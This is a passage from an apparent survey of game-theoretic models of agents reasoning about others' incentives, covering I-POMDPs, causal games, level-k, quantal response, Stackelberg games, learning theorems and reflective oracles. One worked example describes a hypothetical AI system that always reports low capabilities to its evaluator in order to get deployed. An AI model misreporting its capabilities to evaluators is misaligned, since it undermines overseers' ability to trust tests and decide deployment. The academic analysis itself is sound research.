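When agents observe each other in a circle, eliminating irrational behaviour can go on forever, whereas ordinary elimination in a finite game always stops. FayazBakhsh and Fazli give an example with three agents in a ring, each observing the next. Each agent can stay out for a payoff of 0 or join. An agent that joins gains 1 if the agent it can't see joins, and loses 2 if the agent it can see joins. Joining with positive probability is therefore rational only if the unseen agent is at least twice as likely to join as the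 visible one. If all three join with positive probability, no visible agent can join with a probability above 1/2, because no probability exceeds 1. Every agent is visible to another, so this limit applies to all three. Repeating the argument lowers it to 1/4, then 1/8, and so on without end.

If agents see only another agent's actual action, and not the probabilities behind it, there may be no rationalisable behaviour to predict. In matching pennies with one link, the matcher sees the opponent's side and copies it, so no choice by the opponent can be justified. FayazBakhsh and Fazli show that for every network with at least one link, there is a game with this problem.

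Their model assumes that everyone knows who observes whom. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025) developed a logic that doesn't require this assumption, and they apply it to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players have incomplete information. If Bob knows Ann's strategy, he can infer something about the cards from her moves. In the position they study, Ann can safely make her move only if she also knows that Bob knows her strategy, because otherwise she can't count on him to interpret it correctly.

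## Models of an agent that represents others' incentives

Common belief in rationality limits what an agent can expect others to do, but a program also needs a concrete model of them that it can store, update after each observation and use to choose its next action. These models differ mainly in how they handle beliefs about beliefs, which could otherwise nest without end.

### Interactive POMDPs

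Computer scientists often model a single agent acting under uncertainty as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent cannot see the state of the world directly, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and revises it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extends this to several agents. In its interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, an agent's belief assigns probabilities to combinations of a physical state $s$ and a model $m_j$ of another agent $j$. The model can include $j$'s payoffs, what $j$ can observe and what $j$ currently believes. The first agent can therefore predict $j$'s action by solving $j$'s decision problem.

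After taking action $a_i$ and observing $o_i$, agent $i$ revises its belief as follows, where $a$ stands for both agents' actions:

$$b_i^{t}(s^{t}, m_j^{t}) \propto \sum_{s^{t-1},\, m_j^{t-1}} b_i^{t-1}(s^{t-1}, m_j^{t-1}) \sum_{a_j} P(a_j \mid m_j^{t-1})\, T(s^{t} \mid s^{t-1}, a)\, O_i(o_i \mid s^{t}, a) \sum_{o_j} O_j(o_j \mid s^{t}, a)\, P(m_j^{t} \mid m_j^{t-1}, a_j, o_j).$$

The agent predicts the other agent's action from each candidate model, then works out how the two actions change the state ($T$) and how likely its own observation would be ($O_i$). In the last sum, which has no counterpart in an ordinary POMDP, the agent considers everything the other might have observed ($O_j$) and works out how each observation would change the other's beliefs.

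Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the model with a two-agent version of a standard puzzle, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. In each round, an agent can listen, which gives a reward of −1, or open a door, which gives 10 if it finds the gold and −100 if it finds the tiger. An agent that listens hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger's location is reset at random. The agents also hear creaks, which indicate with 90% accuracy whether the other has opened a door. After one growl, opening the opposite door loses 6.5 on average. After two growls from the same side, the agent is 97% sure where the tiger is, and opening the opposite door gains 6.7 on average.

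Suppose an agent has heard two growls from the left, listens again, and hears a third. If it ignores the other agent, it will be 99.5% sure that the tiger is on the left and will expect to gain 9.4 by opening the right-hand door. But the other agent also wants the gold, and there is a 74.5% chance that it heard two matching growls in the first two rounds and opened a door in the third. If it did, the tiger may have moved. An agent that allows for this should be only 90% sure, and should expect to lose 0.7 by opening the right-hand door. This calculation leaves out the creaks, which would usually reveal what the other agent had done.

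The agent in this example assumes that the other agent treats it as part of the environment. A more sophisticated agent would assume that the other is modelling it too. No program can store an endless hierarchy of such models, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut it off at a finite level. At level 0, an agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats others' actions as noise. At level 1, it has beliefs about level-0 agents, as in the example, and each further level adds one layer of beliefs. The electronic mail game suggests that the cut-off can change which actions are rationalisable.

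Even a shallow hierarchy requires a lot of computation. With $M$ candidate models at each level and $l$ levels, solving an I-POMDP takes about as much work as solving $M^l$ POMDPs. Ten models and three levels make a thousand POMDPs, and even one is hard to solve. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce the memory and computation needed to store and update beliefs by keeping a random sample of possible situations, each with its own sampled beliefs for the other agent. Their method doesn't reduce the number of plans that an agent has to compare. Another solver addresses this problem, but according to *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013), the size of its beliefs grows exponentially with how far ahead the other agent plans. In the tiger game, an agent can hear any of six combinations of growl and creak (or silence) each round,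 so there are 7,776 possible histories after five rounds.

Some researchers therefore use an I-POMDP without solving it. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) uses one only to track beliefs. In the experiment, a person teaches a program a rule by sorting cards into two bins, and the program estimates what the person thinks it has learned. For example, if the person seems to think the program has learned that the rule concerns shape, the program can point out that it hasn't yet ruled out the cards' fill. In a study with 30 participants, this feedback led teachers to choose significantly more informative cards. The teacher and program had the same goal, so the study did not test reasoning about conflicting incentives.

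An I-POMDP agent is also limited by its list of candidate models. If no model on the list resembles the other agent, more observations will not necessarily improve its predictions. A suitable list is hard to write when the other agent is also learning.

### Influence diagrams and causal games

A multi-agent influence diagram, which Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced in 2003, is a graph that describes a game from an outside observer's point of view, rather than from one agent's as an I-POMDP does. Circles stand for chance events, squares for decisions and diamonds for payoffs. An arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it decides.

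*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses a job market as an example. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm then decides whether to hire the worker. The firm can see the worker's education but not their temperament, so the graph has no arrow from temperament to the hiring decision. The worker gains 5 by getting the job, and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

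Hammond and colleagues show how one agent's strategy depends on another's by adding a node for each agent's decision rule and one for each fixed feature of the game, such as the share of hard workers or the firm's payoffs. Arrows between events and decisions do not show this dependence. They also give a test for which possible arrows between the new nodes are needed. If both agents best respond, the worker's rule depends on the firm's rule but not directly on the firm's payoffs. A worker who knows how the firm hires can therefore ignore its payoffs until something makes the firm change its hiring.

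Suppose a quarter of workers are hard-working, and the firm prefers to hire someone if the chance that they are hard-working exceeds one third. In one Nash equilibrium, all the hard workers and two thirds of the lazy ones go to university, so exactly a third of graduates are hard-working. The firm is then indifferent between hiring a graduate and not, and it hires 40% of graduates and nobody else. Lazy workers are indifferent between going to university and not, because a 40% chance of a job worth 5 just covers the cost of university. Now suppose a new law sends everyone to university.

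| | Before the law | After the law, if the firm keeps its rule | After the law, if the firm adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates hired | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Hard worker's average payoff | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Lazy worker's average payoff | 0 | 0 | −2 |

When every worker has a degree, only a quarter of graduates are hard-working, and the firm does better by hiring none of them. Each worker loses 2 under the law, but someone who had learned the firm's hiring rule from past data, without knowing its payoffs, would predict that the law makes no difference to workers.

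A causal game is an influence diagram whose arrows stand for causes. It can represent a change made after the agents have fixed their strategies, or one made before, so that they can respond. The effect may also depend on which equilibrium the agents play. The job market, for instance, has another equilibrium in which nobody studies and the firm hires nobody. Hammond and colleagues therefore ask whether an effect occurs in every equilibrium. To answer this, a program has to find the equilibria. The graph can show which parts of the game the program can solve separately, but computing a Nash equilibrium is still hard in general.

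### Agents with different beliefs about the game

Hammond and colleagues assume that every agent knows the same game and its payoffs. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) drop this assumption in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*. They give each agent its own influence diagram of the game and beliefs about the other agents' diagrams.

In their example, a person tests an AI system before deciding whether to deploy it. The system has high capabilities with probability 10%, and reports them as high or low. It gets a payoff of 1 if the person deploys it and −1 otherwise. The person can see the true capabilities and is testing for honesty. Deploying an honest system is worth 1 to the person, and deploying a dishonest one is worth −5. But the system wrongly believes that this is a test for dangerous capabilities, that the person sees only its report, and that the person wants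 to deploy it only if its capabilities are low.

Foxabbott and colleagues solve the game from the innermost belief outwards.

1. The system believes that the person expects a truthful report.
2. A person who expected this, and who feared high capabilities, would deploy the system if it reported low ones.
3. The system therefore always reports low capabilities and expects always to be deployed.
4. The real person anticipates the report, compares it with the truth, and deploys the system only if the two match.

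The system is deployed 90% of the time and receives an average payoff of 0.8, but it would have received 1 by being honest. It responds optimally to the incentives it attributes to the person, and does worse because it is wrong about those incentives.

No common prior can produce these beliefs, because the system gives the true situation a probability of zero. Nash equilibrium is also a poor guide here, because it requires the person to respond well in the real game but does not restrict what they would do in the game that exists only in the system's beliefs. The system might then expect the person to act at random in that game, even though it believes the person is rational. Foxabbott and colleagues' procedure avoids this, and they conclude that it respects common knowledge of rationality. That conclusion seems a little strong, since the chain has to start with assumed behaviour, in this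 case the truthful report.

### Level-k reasoning and the guessing game

Economists use the same kind of chain to describe people who think only a few steps ahead. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 agent follows a simple rule, such as choosing at random, and a level-k agent best responds to level $k-1$:

$$a_k \in \arg\max_a u(a, a_{k-1}).$$

The best-known illustration is a game in which each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. The average cannot exceed 100, so no number above 66.7 is worth naming. If nobody goes above 66.7, no number above 44.4 is worth naming, and so on until only 0 is left. This uses a slightly looser form of elimination, which also removes numbers that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. A level-0 player who guesses at random averages 50, so a level-1 player names 33 and a level-2 player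 names 22. A level-$k$ player names $50 \times (2/3)^k$, which falls below 1 only at level 10.

When the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran the game of guessing two-thirds of the average in the 1990s, players' first guesses averaged about 36. In a later Danish newspaper competition, 19,196 entrants guessed about 33 on average, with many choosing 33.3 and a smaller group choosing 22.2. The best guess was therefore about 22, and someone who assumed that everyone was rational and said 0 would have lost. An incentive-aware agent's best action against real opponents may thus be one that iterated elimination removes. Researchers have since used similar games to estimate how many steps ahead language models reason.

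A level-k agent is always sure that everyone else is exactly one step behind it. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, agents instead expect a mixture of all lower levels. The share of the population at level $k$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\tau$, and a level-$k$ agent rescales the shares of the levels below it so that they add up to 1:

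$$f(k) = e^{-\tau}\frac{\tau^k}{k!}, \qquad g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} f(i)} \quad \text{for } h < k.$$

If $\tau$ is 1.5, a level-2 player in the guessing game expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. Their average guess would be 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so the level-2 player guesses 26.7. A level-3 player guesses 23.9, and even players at the highest levels never guess below about 22, because they still expect some people to guess at random. The average guess across the whole population is 33.5, close to the result of the newspaper competition.

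Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, turn the cognitive hierarchy into a procedure for an agent that plays repeatedly. The agent starts with an estimate $a/b$ of the average level. After seeing opponents play at levels $k_1, \dots, k_m$, it changes the estimate to

$$\frac{a + k_1 + \dots + k_m}{b + m}.$$

With $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, the estimate starts at 1.5. If the next three opponents play at levels 3, 3 and 4, it rises to 13/5 = 2.6. The update takes almost no computation, but the agent must then recompute the best responses for every level up to its own. In the simpler level-k version, it can compute them once and reuse them. Zhu and colleagues present the procedure as a computable special case of an I-POMDP.

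To keep the formula computable, Zhu and colleagues use an approximation that ignores the value of learning more about an opponent, so the agent never makes a move just to test how its opponent thinks. The formula also assumes that the agent can observe each opponent's level of reasoning, when in practice it sees only actions. Someone who says 33 may have reasoned one step, or may have read about the newspaper competition and misremembered the answer. The paper is purely theoretical, so it offers no evidence on how much these simplifications worsen the agent's decisions.

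### Quantal response

Level-k agents may have the wrong beliefs about others, but they never make a mistake in acting on them. Quantal response allows for such mistakes. An agent chooses better actions more often, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the usual version, the probability that agent $n$ chooses action $a$ under belief $\mu$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda u_n(a, \mu)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda u_n(a', \mu)}},$$

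where the precision parameter $\lambda$ measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. The following table shows how often an agent with two actions chooses the better one when it is worth 1 more than the other.

| Precision $\lambda$ | Better action | Worse action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, every agent responds in this way and correctly anticipates how often the others will make each mistake. Quantal responders play every action with positive probability, including dominated ones, so their behaviour is not strictly rationalisable. It comes close when $\lambda$ is high and mistakes greatly reduce the agent's payoff.

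### Inferring payoffs from behaviour

All these models need the other agents' payoffs, which an agent often has to infer from what they do. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a general method for this called Bayesian inverse planning. The observer starts with a model that predicts actions from an agent's goal $g$ and belief $b$, and runs it backwards:

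$$P(g, b \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid g, b)\, P(g, b).$$

Suppose a used-car owner refuses an offer of $450, and the buyer thinks it equally likely that keeping the car is worth $400 or $800 to the owner. If the owner is a quantal responder with a precision of 1 when payoffs are in hundreds of dollars, an owner who values the car at $400 would refuse 38% of the time, and one who values it at $800 would refuse 97% of the time. The buyer should therefore put the chance of the higher value at 0.97/(0.97 + 0.38) = 72%. But an owner with the lower value might also refuse because they mistakenly believe someone will offer $700 next week. The buyer cannot tell from a single refusal whether the owner has a high payoff from keeping the car or an optimistic belief about future offers, so the method estimates both together.

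With enough observations, quantal response makes it possible to measure payoffs. Rearranging the formula for two actions gives

$$u_n(a, \mu) - u_n(a', \mu) = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{P(a)}{P(a')}.$$

If an agent chooses one action 73% of the time and the other 27%, and $\lambda$ is 1, the payoff gap is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. With a hundred choices, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would be roughly 0.55 to 1.45. If $\lambda$ were 2, the same choices would imply a gap of only 0.5. The observer can still predict the agent's behaviour without separating $\lambda$ from the payoffs, because the choice probabilities depend only on their product. But it cannot tell how much the agent cares about the outcome.

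A perfect best responder would always choose the better action, whether its payoff was higher by 0.01 or 100, so an observer could learn from its choices which action is better but not by how much. This matters in a Stackelberg game, where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and responds. For example, a patrol might guard the northern of two smuggling routes with probability $x$ and the southern one otherwise. A smuggler gets 3 for using the northern route unguarded, 1 for using the southern route unguarded, and 0 if the patrol is there. The northern route is then better by $3(1-x) - x = 3 - 4x$ on average, so the smuggler should switch to the south when $x$ exceeds 75%.

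Suppose the patrol doesn't know these payoffs. If the smuggler is a quantal responder with $\lambda = 1$, the patrol can leave the north unguarded for a while and see the smuggler go there 95% of the time, which implies a gap of 3. If the patrol then guards each route half the time, it will see the smuggler go north 73% of the time, which implies a gap of 1. The gap is linear in $x$, so these two points show that the switch is at 75%, without the patrol having to try that value. A perfectly rational smuggler would go north every time in both cases. With that smuggler, the patrol would have to keep changing $x$ until the smuggler switched, and each attempt would reveal only whether the switching point was higher or lower.

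That search is quick with two routes, but when there are many, a route may be the smuggler's best choice only for a tiny range of patrol strategies, which could take a very long time to find. A quantal responder uses every route occasionally and so provides evidence about all of them. In *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022), Wu, Weiran Shen, Fei Fang and Haifeng Xu proved that quantal responses make a follower's payoffs more efficient to learn, and called this the "blessing of bounded rationality".

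An agent's errors help the observer only when its precision is neither too low nor too high. An agent with a precision of 0 chooses at random and reveals nothing. With a precision of 10 and a payoff gap of 1, the agent chooses the worse action only about once in 22,000 choices, so in practice it is as uninformative as a perfectly rational agent. Perfect rationality can also help an observer who only needs to tell which of a few known possibilities is true. If the used-car owner had been perfectly rational and expected no other offers, the refusal of 450 dollars would have settled the question.

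### Followers who respond imperfectly

A leader who knows the follower's payoffs can still go wrong by relying on the follower to respond perfectly. The standard solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the follower always best responds and breaks ties in the leader's favour. In the ride-hailing example from the beginning, the platform is the leader and a driver is the follower. The platform gets the most trips accepted by showing its message for all generous riders and 62.5% of the others. This lowers the average chance of a tip to exactly the 50% that drivers require. Drivers are then indifferent between accepting and refusing, and if they refuse, no rider gets a car.

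Wu studies a more cautious solution, the robust Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader assumes that the follower may choose any action that is less than $\delta$ worse than the best one, and prepares for whichever of these is worst for the leader:

$$\max_x \; \min_{a \in B_\delta(x)} u_L(x, a), \qquad B_\delta(x) = \{a : u_F(x, a) > \max_{a'} u_F(x, a') - \delta\}.$$

Here $u_L$ and $u_F$ are the leader's and the follower's payoffs. Applying this to the platform, with the driver's payoff again in percentage points, gives the following results.

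| $\delta$ | Other riders who get the message | Chance of a tip with the message | Riders who get a car | Driver's average gain per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, if drivers accept when indifferent | 62.5% | 50% | 75% | 0 |
| 5 | 50% | 55% | 67% | 3.3 |
| 10 | 40% | 60% | 60% | 6 |
| 50 | 0% | 100% | 33% | 16.7 |

The message sent to half of the other riders in the original example is therefore the robust choice when $\delta = 5$. The platform loses some trips by choosing robustly, and most of the control it gives up goes to the drivers. They gain more when the platform trusts them less to respond exactly.

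Wu proves that a robust equilibrium always exists. In a two-agent game, a program can find the standard equilibrium, a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, by solving one linear program for each of the follower's actions. But Wu shows that computing the robust version exactly is intractable, and gives an approximation method whose running time grows somewhat faster than any polynomial in the size of the game. Wu also proves nearly tight bounds on how many observations a leader needs to learn a robust strategy when it does not know the follower's payoffs.

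Unlike quantal response, the robust solution needs no assumption about how often the follower makes each mistake, but the leader must assume a limit on how large the mistakes can be. If the platform sets $\delta$ to 5 and drivers sometimes pass up gains of 8 points, they may refuse every trip that carries the message.

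## Theorems on whether agents can learn to predict one another

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that agents who start with different beliefs about one another can learn to play a Nash equilibrium. The agents play the same game repeatedly and see every action. Each has a prior over the strategies the others might use, updates it by Bayes' rule, and always plays a best response to its current belief. If every prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, play eventually gets arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

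A strategy in a repeated game is a rule that maps every possible history to an action, or to probabilities of actions. "Copy the opponent's last move" is such a rule, and so is "update these beliefs by Bayes' rule and best respond". An opponent that learns therefore follows one fixed rule throughout, even as its actions change, so agents can learn about each other while all of them are revising their beliefs.

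### How a grain of truth leads to accurate forecasts

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 1/1000 to its opponent's real strategy, which is deterministic. The agent's prior then gives the actual sequence of moves a probability that can never fall below 1/1000, because the true hypothesis alone contributes that much. This probability halves each time the agent gives the opponent's next move only a 50% chance. Ten halvings would take it to 1/1024, so the agent can be that unsure at most nine times, however long the game lasts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version, which states that if the truth has prior probability $w$, the agent's total prediction loss over the whole game has an upper limit proportional to $\log(1/w)$.

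A best response to an accurate forecast is nearly a best response to what the others actually do. So once all the agents forecast accurately, they are close to equilibrium, although their beliefs about moves that nobody makes may stay wrong.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, discuss an example from Kalai and Lehrer based on the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its victim loses 5. Each agent considers only strategies that cooperate up to some round, or until the other agent defects if that happens sooner, and then defect forever. An agent that thinks its opponent will probably cooperate through round 10 does best by cooperating through round 9. That strategy is of the same kind, so each agent's best response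 is one the other has considered. Depending on their priors and their patience, the agents may cooperate forever or end up defecting forever. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria of the repeated game, and we cannot tell from the theorem which to expect.

The agents in the theorem don't need to know one another's payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the agents would have no use for this information, because they don't assume that the others are optimising. Agents can therefore reach equilibrium by watching one another for long enough, without being incentive-aware. Knowing the others' payoffs could help them learn faster by suggesting a better prior, but a prior that rules out irrational play loses its grain of truth as soon as an opponent makes a mistake.

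### Why the condition is hard to meet

A grain of truth is easy to arrange if the agents have nothing to learn. If each agent considers only the strategy that the other plays in some Nash equilibrium, the priors are correct from the start. At the other extreme, no prior can give every strategy a positive probability, because there are uncountably many strategies.

In the cases in between, an agent's best response may lie outside the set of strategies that its opponent considers. For example, an agent's prior might include every opponent program that chooses its move within one second. To predict the next move, the agent has to run a great many of these programs, so it takes longer than a second itself. If two such agents play each other, neither one's prior includes the other.

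Meulemans and colleagues explain that adding the missing strategy to the list can create the same problem for the other agent. If agent 2 adds agent 1's strategy to its list, its beliefs change, and so does its best response. The new best response may be missing from agent 1's list. If agent 1 adds it, agent 1's own best response changes, and so on. The agents need a set of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

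### Nachbar's theorem

John Nachbar proved in 1997, and more generally in 2005, that in many games no set of strategies with certain natural properties can do this. The theorem covers repeated games in which no agent has a weakly dominant action, one that is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better. It also requires that the payoff an agent can guarantee with a single action be lower than the payoff it can get by responding to a known opponent, even one trying to minimise that payoff. In matching pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, these payoffs are 0 and 1/2. In Wyeth and colleagues' version, no set of strategies can have all of the following properties.

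- Learnability: each agent learns to predict the other's actions.
- Caution and symmetry: the set includes simple variations on each of its strategies, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
- Purity: for every strategy that randomises, the set includes a deterministic one that uses only actions to which the first gives at least some minimum probability.
- Consistency: each agent always has an approximately best response within the set.

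Matching pennies shows why. Suppose the set contains a best response, $s$, to the matcher's beliefs. We can assume that $s$ is deterministic, because a rational agent randomises only between actions it thinks equally good, and purity provides a deterministic strategy that picks among them. By symmetry, the set also includes the strategy "work out what $s$ would show, then show the other side". If the opponent uses that strategy, a matcher using $s$ loses every round. But by learnability the matcher comes to predict this opponent, and a player who can predict its opponent can win every round. So $s$ is not a best response, which contradicts the assumption.

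### Foster and Young's perturbed payoffs

In a related 2001 result, Dean Foster and Peyton Young added a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff before the first round. In a game like matching pennies, rational agents then almost surely fail to learn to predict each other, and their play does not approach a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose the matcher now gets $1 + e$ for a match on heads and 1 for a match on tails, and cares only about the current round. It is indifferent between heads and tails only if it believes the opponent will show heads with probability exactly $1/(2+e)$. Each history of play leads to one belief, and there are only countably many finite histories, so only countably many values of $e$ could produce a tie. If $e$ is drawn from a continuous distribution, it differs from all of these values with probability 1. The matcher therefore never has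 a reason to randomise, and neither does its opponent.

Two agents who never randomise are in principle predictable. In matching pennies, if the opponent learned to predict the matcher, it would win every round, and a matcher that could predict the opponent would respond by switching sides. At least one of them must therefore be forecasting badly or passing up an easy gain. This argument relies on nature drawing the payoffs only once. If each agent privately received new payoffs every round, its deterministic choices would look random to the other, which is Harsanyi's defence of mixed strategies.

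### Learners who do not know others' payoffs

Nachbar's theorem and Foster and Young's both concern agents with beliefs, but Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell (2003) studied agents that just keep adjusting their strategies. They call an adjustment rule uncoupled if it may depend on the agent's own payoffs and on what everyone is currently playing, but not on the others' payoffs. They proved that, under a regularity condition, no smooth uncoupled rule in continuous time leads to the Nash equilibrium in every game that has exactly one.

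Their proof uses a game with three agents, but the idea is visible in matching pennies. Let $x$ be the probability that the matcher shows heads and $y$ the probability that the opponent does. In equilibrium $x$ has to make the opponent indifferent, so it depends only on the opponent's payoffs. If those payoffs change a little, the equilibrium value of $x$ changes while $y$ stays at 1/2. The matcher has to stand still at the equilibrium, wherever that is, but it does not know the opponent's payoffs. It must therefore stand still whenever $y$ is 1/2, whatever $x$ is. The same goes for the opponent whenever $x$ is 1/2. Near the equilibrium, the adjustments must then look like this:

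$$\frac{dx}{dt} \approx \alpha\,(y - \tfrac12), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} \approx \beta\,(x - \tfrac12).$$

Neither equation has a term that pulls an agent's own strategy back towards 1/2. Depending on the signs of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the agents either circle the equilibrium or, from almost every starting point, move away from it. The regularity condition excludes circling, a borderline case in which small effects that this approximation omits could still bring the agents to the equilibrium.

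This impossibility result is the most relevant of the three to incentive awareness, because the agents fail when they lack information about one another's payoffs. They may not need that information to do well, though. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2000 that simple uncoupled rules lead average play to the set of correlated equilibria. They later found that uncoupled rules can also reach Nash equilibrium if agents remember past play and experiment at random, in effect searching for an equilibrium until they find one by chance.

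### Reflective oracles

The first large set of strategies to contain the best responses of agents who consider every strategy in the set possible uses reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary black box that programs can consult, and it may return answers that no program could compute. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. A query to a reflective oracle consists of a program's code, a history and a number $p$. The oracle returns yes if the program's probability of showing heads next is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. The program in the query may itself consult the oracle, and a program may also submit a query about itself.

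Letting a program ask about its own behaviour usually leads to contradictions. Suppose a program asks an oracle whether the program itself is more likely to show heads than tails, then shows whichever side the oracle says is less likely. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always shows tails, and if it always answers no, the program always shows heads, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program shows heads exactly half the time, which is when the oracle may answer at random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that a single oracle can be consistent in this way for all programs.

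In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used such an oracle to attack the grain of truth problem. Their set consists of all strategies that some program can carry out with the oracle's help, which includes every computable strategy. An agent can have a prior that gives positive probability to each of them. To choose between two actions worth $V_1$ and $V_2$ on a scale from 0 to 1, it constructs a program that picks the first with probability

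$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(V_1 - V_2)$$

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. The answer identifies the better action, and if the two are equally good, either answer will do. The agent's best response is then itself a program that consults the oracle, so it belongs to the set that the other agents consider.

Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. In a computable repeated game, Bayesian agents with a prior over this set come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, agents that care little about the future end up showing heads about half the time without being told to randomise.

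Wyeth and colleagues also consider agents who don't know the rules of the game. Best responding is no longer enough, because an agent may believe that trying something new is too dangerous and so never find out that it was wrong. These agents instead use Thompson sampling, in which they pick one hypothesis at random, weighted by their current beliefs, act as if it were true for a while, then pick again. In any computable game, the probability that each agent's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response then tends to 1. The agents need not know at the start that other agents exist.

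This does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because each has a condition that is not met here. Nachbar's theorem requires purity, which fails because the set contains a strategy that, in round $t$, queries the oracle about what program $t$ would do and does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the set is one of those programs, so it eventually takes an action that this strategy would never take. Foster and Young's argument requires payoffs that can be any real number, but here they must be computable. The oracle's answers also affect the agents' beliefs enough to produce the exact ties that randomising requires. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem does not apply because it concerns smooth rules that respond to current strategies, and these agents take the whole history into account.

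However, no ordinary program can be such an agent. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, but nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are. This is much weaker than ordinary approximation, such as computing π, where a program can stop at ten correct digits because the remaining error has a known bound.

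All the agents must also consult the same oracle. Different reflective oracles can give different answers, so two agents that use different ones may fail to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify in general. They suggest, speculatively, that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. For competing agents from different developers, the assumption is close to saying that they agreed in advance on how to reason about one another.

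### Agents that also predict themselves

All the agents so far have assumed that their own choice tells them nothing about what the others are about to do. Meulemans and colleagues drop this assumption. Their agents form beliefs about universes, where a universe is a program that generates both the agent's own actions and everything it observes. The agent has to predict its own actions, and it treats them as evidence about which universe it is in.

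Such agents can cooperate where standard ones would not. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, suppose an agent thinks that its opponent will make the same choice with probability $r$. It then expects $3r - 5(1-r) = 8r - 5$ from cooperating and $5(1-r)$ from defecting, so cooperation is better if $r$ is above 10/13, or about 77%. An exact copy of the agent is certain to make the same choice, so the agent cooperates with it.

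Most game theorists would object that the agent's choice has no effect on the copy it plays against. Whatever the copy does, defecting gains the agent 2 or 5 more than cooperating, so cooperation is dominated and not rationalisable. This is an old dispute between causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes, and evidential decision theory, which evaluates it by what else one should expect on learning that one has taken it. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view for agents of this kind. Such an agent will sometimes play actions that iterated elimination would remove.

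They define a new equilibrium, the embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does as well as it can given how similar the agents actually are. In a weaker, subjective version, each agent does as well as it can given how similar it believes they are. They prove that agents with a grain of truth come to play approximately a subjective embedded equilibrium, and reach an embedded equilibrium only under additional conditions.

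Meulemans and colleagues show that designers need not build in the expectation of similarity, because it follows from a Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. If one agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, two unrelated agents take about 2,000, but two copies take little more than 1,000. The prior therefore favours universes in which other agents resemble the one doing the reasoning. This is a more sensible starting point for two assistants built on the same underlying model than for a buyer facing an unfamiliar seller.

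Meulemans and colleagues provide the grain of truth with a reflective universal inductor, their alternative to the reflective oracle. It answers queries about a single object, the agent's own prior over universes, rather than about each program separately. Those universes may contain agents that query the same inductor, so its definition is also circular, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent version exists. Their construction limits how many queries a program can make per action, so the agent can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, whereas an agent with a reflective oracle can plan over an infinite future. An ordinary program cannot compute either the inductor or the reflective oracle exactly.

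### Reasonably reasoning language models

Kang (2026) argues in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that language models can converge to equilibrium without an oracle or special training. Kang calls an agent "reasonably reasoning" if it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and its play eventually becomes approximately a best response to those beliefs. Unlike Kalai and Lehrer's agents, it may play poorly for a long time first. Kang proves that if all agents are of this kind and their priors contain a grain of truth, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

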